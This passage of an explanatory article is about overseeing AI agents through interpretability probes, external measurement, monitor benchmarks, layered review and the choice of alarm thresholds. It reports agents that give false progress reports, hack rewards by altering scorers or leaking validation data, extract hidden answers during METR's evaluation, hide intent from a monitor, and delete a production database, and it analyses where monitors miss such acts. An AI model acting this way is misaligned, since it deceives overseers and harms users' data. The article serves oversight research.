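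The evidence for the second condition is mainly examples like these, which the researchers interpreted by eye. The evidence that plans guide actions is stronger. Bush and colleagues made two sets of 200 levels, with a short and a long route in each level, and changed the activations so that the network would represent the short route as unused. In one set, the routes were for the agent, which took the long one in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they changed. In the other set, the routes were for a box, which the agent pushed the long way in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Random changes of similar size had average success rates of 28 to 34 percent for the agent's route and 4 to 32 percent for the box's.

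### How the network builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the memory of the 2024 network and labelled 59 of them path channels. In a "box down" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the agent will push a box down from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two pushes through the same square in different directions at different times.

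The network builds a path in stages. First, the weights that process the image of the board produce high activations next to boxes and targets. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, then copy a high activation to the next square, so that paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. If a box is six squares from its target in a straight line, the two ends meet after each has grown by three. The weights that turn a path round a corner are weaker, so the network tends to continue straight while it can.

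When a path runs into a wall, the same copying weights carry the wall's negative activations back along the path and erase its last few squares, which leaves room for another route to grow. If there are two routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. The network then passes that route to channels that pick out the agent's next move.

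The researchers checked this account by altering parts of the mechanism. In one level, they made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. In another, which had two equally good routes, they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active.

To test the labels as a whole, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Part of that difference could have come from the larger number of channels, so they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3 percent. The path channels hold most of what the network needs to remember, but an overseer who watched only those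 channels would miss some of it, since erasing the others also lowered the solve rate.

They also changed activations in the path channels to redirect the agent or a box. The table shows the percentage of attempts that changed the agent's move as intended, both for this method and for the earlier probes.

| What the researchers changed | Average over alternative moves | At least one alternative worked |
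|---|---|---|
| Agent moves, through a probe | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Box moves, through a probe | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent moves, through path channels | – | 53.2 |
| Box moves, through path channels | – | 86.3 |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues compare their channels with the probes' higher figures, which is fair because their own test also accepted any alternative move. They conclude that probes mix the causal channels with others that only correlate with the agent's moves. The results for the agent support this well, but for boxes the advantage is under four points and could be due to chance.

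They explain the lower score for agent moves by noting that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and they didn't separate the two situations. This probably also explains why Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent so reliably. In their levels, all the boxes were in another part of the board, so the agent first had to walk there. A feature can control behaviour in one situation and have little effect in another, so overseers need to test it in the situations they care about.

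Four other DRCs, trained separately, developed similar channels and the same kinds of connections between them. The researchers still can't explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving it by a single square sometimes changes the plan. They had two advantages that overseers of a language model lack. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, and they knew in advance that a plan would consist of directions.

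### Whether the network has a goal of its own

A plan shows what the agent will do, but an overseer also wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap holds water in but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches for network weights that earn a high reward. If the trained network also searches for good plans, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it scores them by is its mesa-objective.

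The mesa-objective is learned in training, not written down by a person. Training keeps whatever objective led to good results on the training tasks, and that objective may differ from the reward. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors, or for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

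Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues claim that their network is a mesa-optimiser, and that this settles whether such agents exist. They regard the growth and pruning of paths as its search, and the path activations as its learned value function. Targets raise these activations, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the route with the higher activation.

A long path is no weaker than a short one, so this value leaves out the penalty of 0.1 per step. The network still usually takes the short path, since paths grow at a limited speed and a short one connects first. To test whether the network favors short paths themselves or whichever path connects first, the researchers set its memory by hand so that a 13-square route and a 7-square route were each two squares from completion. The network chose the 13-square route, but switched to the 7-square route when the longer one was missing three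 squares and the shorter one two.

The claim that the network searches is well supported, because partial routes compete and the network drops those that fail. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had tentatively concluded the opposite, partly because they looked for a separate value attached to each plan and didn't find one. The later study suggests the value was in the same numbers as the plan.

This overlap makes the claim about an objective harder to accept. A path activation shows where a box will go and, as the researchers interpret it, how good that destination is. Its strength also depends on how straight the path is and on fixed biases between directions. The researchers say only that it resembles a value function. One could also describe the network as a procedure for joining boxes to targets, with no separately represented objective. A more direct test would be to make the network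 represent an empty square as a target and see whether its plans shift to that square. If they did, overseers would have found something that works like a goal and that they could read and change.

The researchers call the gap between the reward and the learned value benign, and for Sokoban that seems right. The longer route takes six more pushes, which lower the reward by 0.6, while finishing the level earns 10. The evidence comes from a single level and appeared only after the researchers altered the network's memory. But the gap is harmless only because the missing penalty is small and speed usually makes up for it. If the shop penalised its agent for every command that altered the old database, the agent might instead learn to take the first workable plan it found. In training, such plans might rarely touch the old database, so the agent would seem to have learned the penalty until the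 first workable plan was one that wiped the old records.

The DRC's value output would not reveal this kind of gap. Training fits that output to the total reward, including step penalties. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues predicted at least 95 percent of its variation from activations averaged over the board, probably because those averages reflect how many squares the agent still has to cross. But the agent doesn't use the value output to choose its moves, so an overseer who read it would get a good forecast of the reward and learn nothing about how the network ranks its plans.

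### Estimates of success in language models

Most language models have no value output, so researchers train probes to predict success from their activations. The activation classifiers that monitor deployed models use the same technique. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained linear probes on the activations a model computes after reading a question but before answering it. Using trivia questions from TriviaQA, the probes learned a direction that predicts whether the answer will be correct. For an agent, this would correspond to estimating the value of the starting state.

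Predictions can be less accurate for models that reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also probed activations before the model had generated anything. In one test, probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to high reasoning effort, predicted whether a majority vote over five answers would be correct. The AUROC was 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a small neural network. With standard generation, the small network had little or no advantage over the linear probe. The paper suggests that the activations still contain the information in the reasoning setting, but in a form that a linear probe can't fully separate.

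An alarm with either AUROC would be weak. If the scores of successes and failures are normally distributed with equal spread, and the overseers accept false alarms on 10 percent of successes, an alarm with an AUROC of 0.64 would catch about 22 percent of failures, and one with an AUROC of 0.76 would catch about 39 percent.

It is also unclear whether such a probe measures the model's own expectation of success. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* also trained probes to predict how difficult questions are for people, and linear probes did about as well at this as small networks. A probe for success may therefore rely on signs that a question is hard in general. Such a probe would still be useful on similar questions, but it might not transfer to tasks that are hard for different reasons. Overseers could check this by training a probe on each of two models with different strengths. If each probe measures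 its own model's expectation, their predictions should differ on tasks where the models' abilities differ.

For an agent, the probe would need examples from many points within a run, because the chance of success changes as the agent works. Its labels would also have to come from a strict outcome check, as an external scorer's labels do.

Overseers might compare an internal estimate with an external one and raise an alarm when they diverge. Suppose the agent reports a 95 percent chance of a correct migration, while a probe trained on strict comparisons of old and new orders gives 30 percent. The Sokoban studies did not test such an alarm. To be useful, it would have to detect more failures than the probe alone at the same rate of false alarms. If the agent reports about 95 percent in every run, the gap adds no information to the probe's estimate, and overseers could just set a threshold on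 the probe.

The gap would also miss any mistake that affects both estimates. A probe that recovered KataGo's value estimate from its activations would have given the same overconfident estimate in the games that KataGo lost to its adversary. If developers trained the agent to keep the gap small, it could learn to produce activations that indicate more confidence instead of making its reports more accurate. OpenAI's model similarly learned to hide its intent from a monitor that read its reasoning.

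## Checking progress while the agent runs

Most overseers can't read an agent's activations, so they must judge a run from outside. They can ask the agent how far it has come, read the transcript of its messages, commands and tool results, or measure the part of the world it is meant to change. The agent writes its own report and much of the transcript, so both can describe progress that never happened. In the shop, both could show a finished migration while 300 orders are missing from the new database.

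### An agent that always reported improvement

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) compared these kinds of evidence. They gave a language-model agent a website and asked it to get more visitors to sign up. In each cycle, the agent changed the site, and an evaluator either kept the change or restored the last accepted version.

The true result was the number of simulated visitors who signed up, which a program calculated from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, how large the page was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The random numbers stayed the same throughout a run, so luck couldn't turn a gain into a loss. The simulator ran on a separate network, and before every run the researchers confirmed that the agent couldn't reach it.

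They tried three evaluators. The first relied on the agent's own report and accepted any change that came with edited files and a reason. The second was a stronger language model instructed to reject anything without good evidence. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator controlled three runs of six cycles, for a total of 54 cycles.

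The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cases, but sign-ups didn't rise in 56 percent of them. The table shows how each evaluator judged such claims, with sign-ups averaged over its three runs. The site started with about 33 sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't help | Real improvements rejected | Best sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
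| Transcript judge | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because that evaluator kept only changes that raised sign-ups. Only the other two evaluators' errors are informative. Park and Choi call accepting changes that bring no gain a "progress mirage".

One run that used the agent's own report to check progress shows how the mirage develops. In three cycles the agent removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the page around a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added a line about the service's popularity, an email field and a customer's testimonial. Each sounds like good marketing but slightly lowered sign-ups, which ended at 91. The early changes had such large effects that plausible ideas usually worked. Once the agent had made those changes, plausibility no longer showed which others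 would help.

The transcript judge had the same difficulty. It approved a new headline section with a list of benefits, and sign-ups then fell by 23 because the page had become too large. It also rejected two rewrites over suspected broken links, though they would have gained 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but nothing it read showed how size affected visitors.

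To test this explanation, Park and Choi set another task in which the files contained everything needed for a verdict. The site had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes on this task. The agent's own report was still unreliable, and half of the changes accepted based on it didn't help. In an earlier version of the experiment, 17 percent of the changes the judge accepted on this task didn't help. That version cut off part of the judge's input and left out the exact changes and the judge's earlier verdicts. A judge can therefore fail on an easy task because it lacks information that the overseers could have supplied.

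The agent also saw the evaluator's sign-up counts, which might have helped it think of better changes. When the researchers withheld the counts and returned only "accepted" or "rejected", final sign-ups averaged 110.0 instead of 113.0, and the ranges of the individual runs overlapped. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rejecting harmful changes.

This is a pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model, one open-ended task and three runs per evaluator. The judge's rates imply that four of the nine changes it accepted were harmful and that it rejected three of eight real improvements. It accepted 40 percent of the changes that didn't help and 63 percent of those that did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There are too few data to show how much better the judge was than accepting every change.

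Park and Choi also changed their definition of a mirage, which they disclose. Their registered plan counted only cycles in which sign-ups stayed the same. All three evaluators had a rate of zero under that definition, because every unhelpful change they accepted in the main task lowered sign-ups. The wider definition, which also counts losses, makes more sense because a loss is worse than no change. The size of the gap also depends on the simulator, whose designers decided how much a large page would hurt. Park and Choi reply that experiments on real websites have often found that most ideas experts consider plausible don't improve the measured result, which supports the direction of their finding but not its size.

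Evidence from other tasks supports the same conclusion. Park and Choi cite Advani (2026), who studied agents that confidently said they had completed a task when they had failed. Five judges were tried with five prompts, and no pairing detected these cases reliably. Park and Choi also cite Gabor and colleagues (2025), who found that a language-model judge was very good at detecting reward hacking in programming tasks, and that hidden tests added little. The two results are compatible if the hacks were obvious from the code. Before relying on a transcript judge, overseers should therefore check whether the transcript contains the facts needed to tell if the agent succeeded.

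### What a measurement of the world can miss

A direct measurement can also be too narrow. One of the three improvements that Park and Choi's judge rejected was removing a step that verified email addresses. The simulator counted seven more sign-ups, but the judge objected that they would be unverified, and in a real business that objection might well have been right.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent's progress with both a score and a reviewer. The agent built tests for other AI systems and revised them over ten rounds. Lower scores by those systems counted as progress, so the agent could have succeeded by making the tests impossible. A language model therefore also checked each version against criteria that included correctness and feasibility. In one run, the fifth version lowered the score to 47.4 out of 100, the lowest so far, but failed the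 feasibility check. The agent went back to the third version and, in the eighth round, produced a version that lowered the score to 43.5 and passed every check.

The reviewer was also useful when the measurement didn't change. In a run without human guidance, the first three versions all scored 100, but the first failed all five of the reviewer's criteria and the third failed only two. The reviewer also found a source that the agent claimed to have used but had never retrieved. The saved file, supposedly a chapter on statistics, was an exact copy of a university's home page.

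Real measurements are noisy and slow as well. Suppose 1,000 visitors see the old page, another 1,000 see the new one, and about 10 percent of visitors sign up. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 13, so a change that adds seven sign-ups on average will appear to reduce sign-ups or leave them unchanged about 30 percent of the time. An evaluator that accepts only measured gains would discard many real improvements. It would also accept some harmful changes, which never happened in the simulator.

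### Evidence that a person can review

A person reviewing a long run needs to know which decisions matter and where the evidence for them is. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that measures how well monitors provide this information. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering.

In one part, the researchers deleted requirements from a task's description, and the monitor had to identify which choices in the finished program the remaining text no longer specified. One such choice is how to score unanswered questions in a test, which can reverse a ranking. In another part, they replaced documented behaviour with different behaviour that still passed the existing tests, such as accepting similar answers where the description required exact ones. The third part used real sessions in which a user objected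 to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it. In one case, the agent was about to delete saved data while cleaning up.

Sun and colleagues also propose organising the evidence into what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program first divides the record into small pieces and gives each an identifier and a link to its source. It then groups pieces that belong to the same activity, which in a transcript are the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply. Finally, it groups activities by task and records how they are connected. The program follows fixed rules, and a language model is used only when the monitor reads the graph and reports its findings. For the shop, the graph would put the request to move every order next to the command that deleted 300 of them and the reply that all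 tests passed. The owner could then open each piece in the original record.

The researchers tested eight language models as monitors, with and without the graph. On the real sessions, all eight cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often with the graph, in 3 to 12 more sessions per 100. The best result was still only 61 per 100. The graph also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for pointing to the altered code from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the alteration stayed at 0.60.

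The monitors did worse on longer records. Without the graph, three of the models cited correct evidence in an average of 67 percent of sessions in the shortest third and 42 percent in the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53 percent, recovering less than half of the loss.

Sun and colleagues then gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the graph and instructions for when to review and what to look for, and tried it on five research tasks. In one, the agent had put samples derived from the validation data into the training data, which produced an apparent gain. In another, a test of the connection to an outside service passed only because the agent had reused a stored response. Codex disclosed such problems in all five cases with the review and in none without it. But five selected cases don't show how often the review would help, and the study didn't measure whether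 people made better decisions. The labels for the real sessions come from users' objections, so they leave out any bad decision the user never noticed.

HackBench, another part of Li and colleagues' paper, tests whether monitors can find the exact commands that make up a reward hack. It contains 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. In 41 of them, the agents hacked on their own. In the other 128, a language model inserted the hack and adjusted the later outputs to fit. One hack changes the scoring program to report only the best of several attempts instead of their average. The median transcript contains 264 commands, of which only one is part of a hack.

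The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found on average 73 percent of the hacking commands in a transcript, and 70 percent of the commands it flagged were hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many (69 percent), but only 55 percent of the commands it flagged were hacks. Such a monitor can save a reviewer a lot of reading. But every transcript in the benchmark contains a hack, so the results don't show how many honest runs a monitor would flag. The results may also overstate how well some monitors perform, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for the natural hacks, and any it overlooked are missing from the benchmark.

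The order in which a person sees evidence may matter, even when the evidence is good. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a fictional AI developer whose code is partly written by agents. These methods trace who controls what, what feedback they receive, and how a system can fail even when each part works as planned. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, the researchers warn that reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code and tend to accept its account of what it was trying to do. Even a careful review is then less independent than it looks.

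The analysis identified this risk from public documents and did not measure it in an experiment. But the pattern resembles a result from robotics, where Memmel and colleagues' model scored videos more accurately when it described them before being given the instruction. A reviewer could similarly examine the changes and the measured results, and write down a verdict, before reading the agent's explanation. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps people who review agents.

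A related problem develops over months. As agents write more of a developer's code and tests, reviewers start to judge what is normal by that work. If the agents share a blind spot, the tests they write may fail to reveal it. The shop faced this risk when it let its agent write the twenty tests.

### Layers of review

Nobody can examine every run closely, so developers combine quick checks of every run with thorough checks of a few. In October 2026, OpenAI described a layered review with quick screening, a random sample, a model reviewer, investigation and people. In a design like this, the screening selects runs for closer review. The random sample also includes runs that the screening did not flag, which gives some idea of what the screening misses. A stronger model reads the selected runs in full, an investigation gathers more evidence on those that still look suspicious, and people decide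 what to do.

Each layer of monitoring handles a very different number of cases. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring had covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 had raised a moderate alert, many of them in deliberate tests, and no real conversation had reached the highest level. At most about one run in 10,000 raised an alert, which is few enough for people to investigate. The alert count doesn't show how many problems the monitor missed. Help Net Security reported that people at Anthropic read about thirty summaries a week from a similar layered system.

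Automatic monitoring layers also require computation and maintenance. SecurityWeek reported in August that OpenAI estimates its monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors. When a developer replaces the agent with a new model, the old monitor may continue to evaluate it against the previous model's behavior until someone updates the rules.

### How many flags people can handle

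Suppose a company runs agents 10,000 times a week, and in 100 of these runs the agent reports progress that isn't real. A monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest runs, or 5 percent. People then receive 585 flags, of which 90, or 15 percent, are right. In general, if a share $p$ of runs contain a false report, and the monitor flags a share $c$ of those and a share $f$ of honest runs, the proportion of flags that are right is

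$$\frac{p\,c}{p\,c + (1-p)\,f}$$

This proportion depends strongly on how common false reports are. If only ten of the 10,000 runs contained one, less than 2 percent of the same monitor's flags would be correct. That figure would rise to 96 percent if false reports occurred in 56 percent of runs, as they did in Park and Choi's cycles. A monitor that does very well on a benchmark with many failures can therefore raise mostly false alarms in actual use, if failures are rare there.

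Overseers can adjust the threshold at which the monitor raises a flag. The table is based on the assumptions that the monitor's scores for honest and false reports both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that a person needs 20 minutes per flag.

| Honest runs flagged | False reports caught | All flags | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 95 | 1,085 | 9% | 362 hours |
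| 495 | 90 | 585 | 15% | 195 hours |
| 99 | 73 | 172 | 42% | 57 hours |
| 10 | 43 | 53 | 81% | 18 hours |

Increasing the number of flags from 172 to 585 catches 17 more false reports but takes 413 more reviews, which is about 24 reviews, or eight hours of work, for each additional catch. That is worthwhile if a missed false report leads to the loss of customers' orders, but probably not if it only means running a program again. The company has 60 hours of review time a week, so it couldn't work through 585 flags. It would do better to choose a threshold that produces 172 flags than to let people skim the longer list.

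A second layer can also reduce the load. Suppose a stronger model reads all 585 flagged runs and passes on 90 percent of the correct flags and 20 percent of the wrong ones. People then review 81 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, which takes them 60 hours. This is similar to the time needed with the higher threshold, but it catches eight more false reports. The gain may shrink if both models read the same transcript, because an agent's convincing but false account could mislead them both. They are less likely to make the same mistakes if the second model compares the databases instead.

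Of the 9,415 runs the monitor doesn't flag, ten contain a false report. A random sample of 5 percent, or about 471 runs, will contain 0.5 of these ten on average, and about 60 percent of the time it will contain none. If the overseers find none, they can't conclude that the monitor misses almost nothing, because that result is still compatible with about 60 misses among the unflagged runs. The sample is better at revealing a large failure. If a new kind of false report got past the monitor 100 times in a week, the sample would contain about five of those reports and almost certainly at least one. Reviewers have to check the sampled runs against the state of the world, because a second reading of the transcript may miss the same false reports as the first.

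### When to stop a run

A deadline for reviews requires more staff than the total review time suggests. SecurityWeek reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises a high-priority alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suppose the company applied this rule to all 585 flags, which would arrive at an average of 3.5 an hour around the clock. One person can review only three an hour, so the backlog would keep growing. With two people on duty, 28 percent of flags would wait more than ten minutes, leaving less than the 20 minutes an average review takes. This assumes that review times and the times between flags are exponentially distributed. With three people the share falls to 5 percent, but the company pays for 504 hours of work to complete 195 hours of reviews.

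Pausing every flagged run would also interrupt 495 honest ones. The company could instead use two thresholds, pausing the 53 highest-scoring runs at once and leaving the other 532 flagged runs for ordinary review. Only about ten of the pauses would be needless, but 47 of the 90 flagged runs with false reports would continue until someone reviewed them.

If an action can't be undone, overseers need to check it before the agent takes it. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes another 180 actions in 30 minutes, and the coding agent at PocketOS needed only nine seconds to delete the production database. The shop could refuse to wipe the old database until a separate program had compared every order. This check would run once per migration, so it could be slow and thorough.

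A harmless run may still need to end because it has stopped making progress. In the run that Park and Choi describe, a rule to stop after two cycles without a measured gain and restore the best version would have kept 104 sign-ups instead of 91. But such a rule could stop a run too early, because some tasks get worse before they get better, like the web agent's detour through the log-in page. With noisy measurements, the overseers would also have to wait longer to tell a real standstill from bad luck.

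Someone must also have the authority to stop the agent. When Carlucci and colleagues examined public safety frameworks and regulations, they found a named role that could extend a model's use before an audit was complete, but none that could cut it back. Companies may have such a role internally. If they don't, an alarm can reach people who aren't sure they are allowed to act on it.

### When the evaluator's own figure misleads

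Overseers also rely on outside evaluators to tell them how much they can trust an agent with, and an agent that cheats can distort those evaluators' measurements. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it isn't how long a model can keep working.

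METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
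|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

All three ways of handling the cheating attempts can distort the estimate. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. METR may also have missed some cheating and counted it as success, which would make the figure too high. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success gives a figure far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

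METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test results that OpenAI had supplied, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

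Which figure an overseer uses could determine how much work an agent does unattended. By the lowest figure, the agent can complete about half of the tasks that would take a person a day and a half, and by the highest, about half of those that would take nearly seven working weeks. Neither figure gives the chance of success on a particular task, such as the shop's migration. The overseers would have to measure that on similar migrations with a strict check.

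METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more concerned if a later model misbehaved much less visibly. Fewer alarms could mean that the agent has improved, or that it has learned to escape detection, as OpenAI's earlier model did. METR adds that an ordinary evaluation before release can't determine which has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
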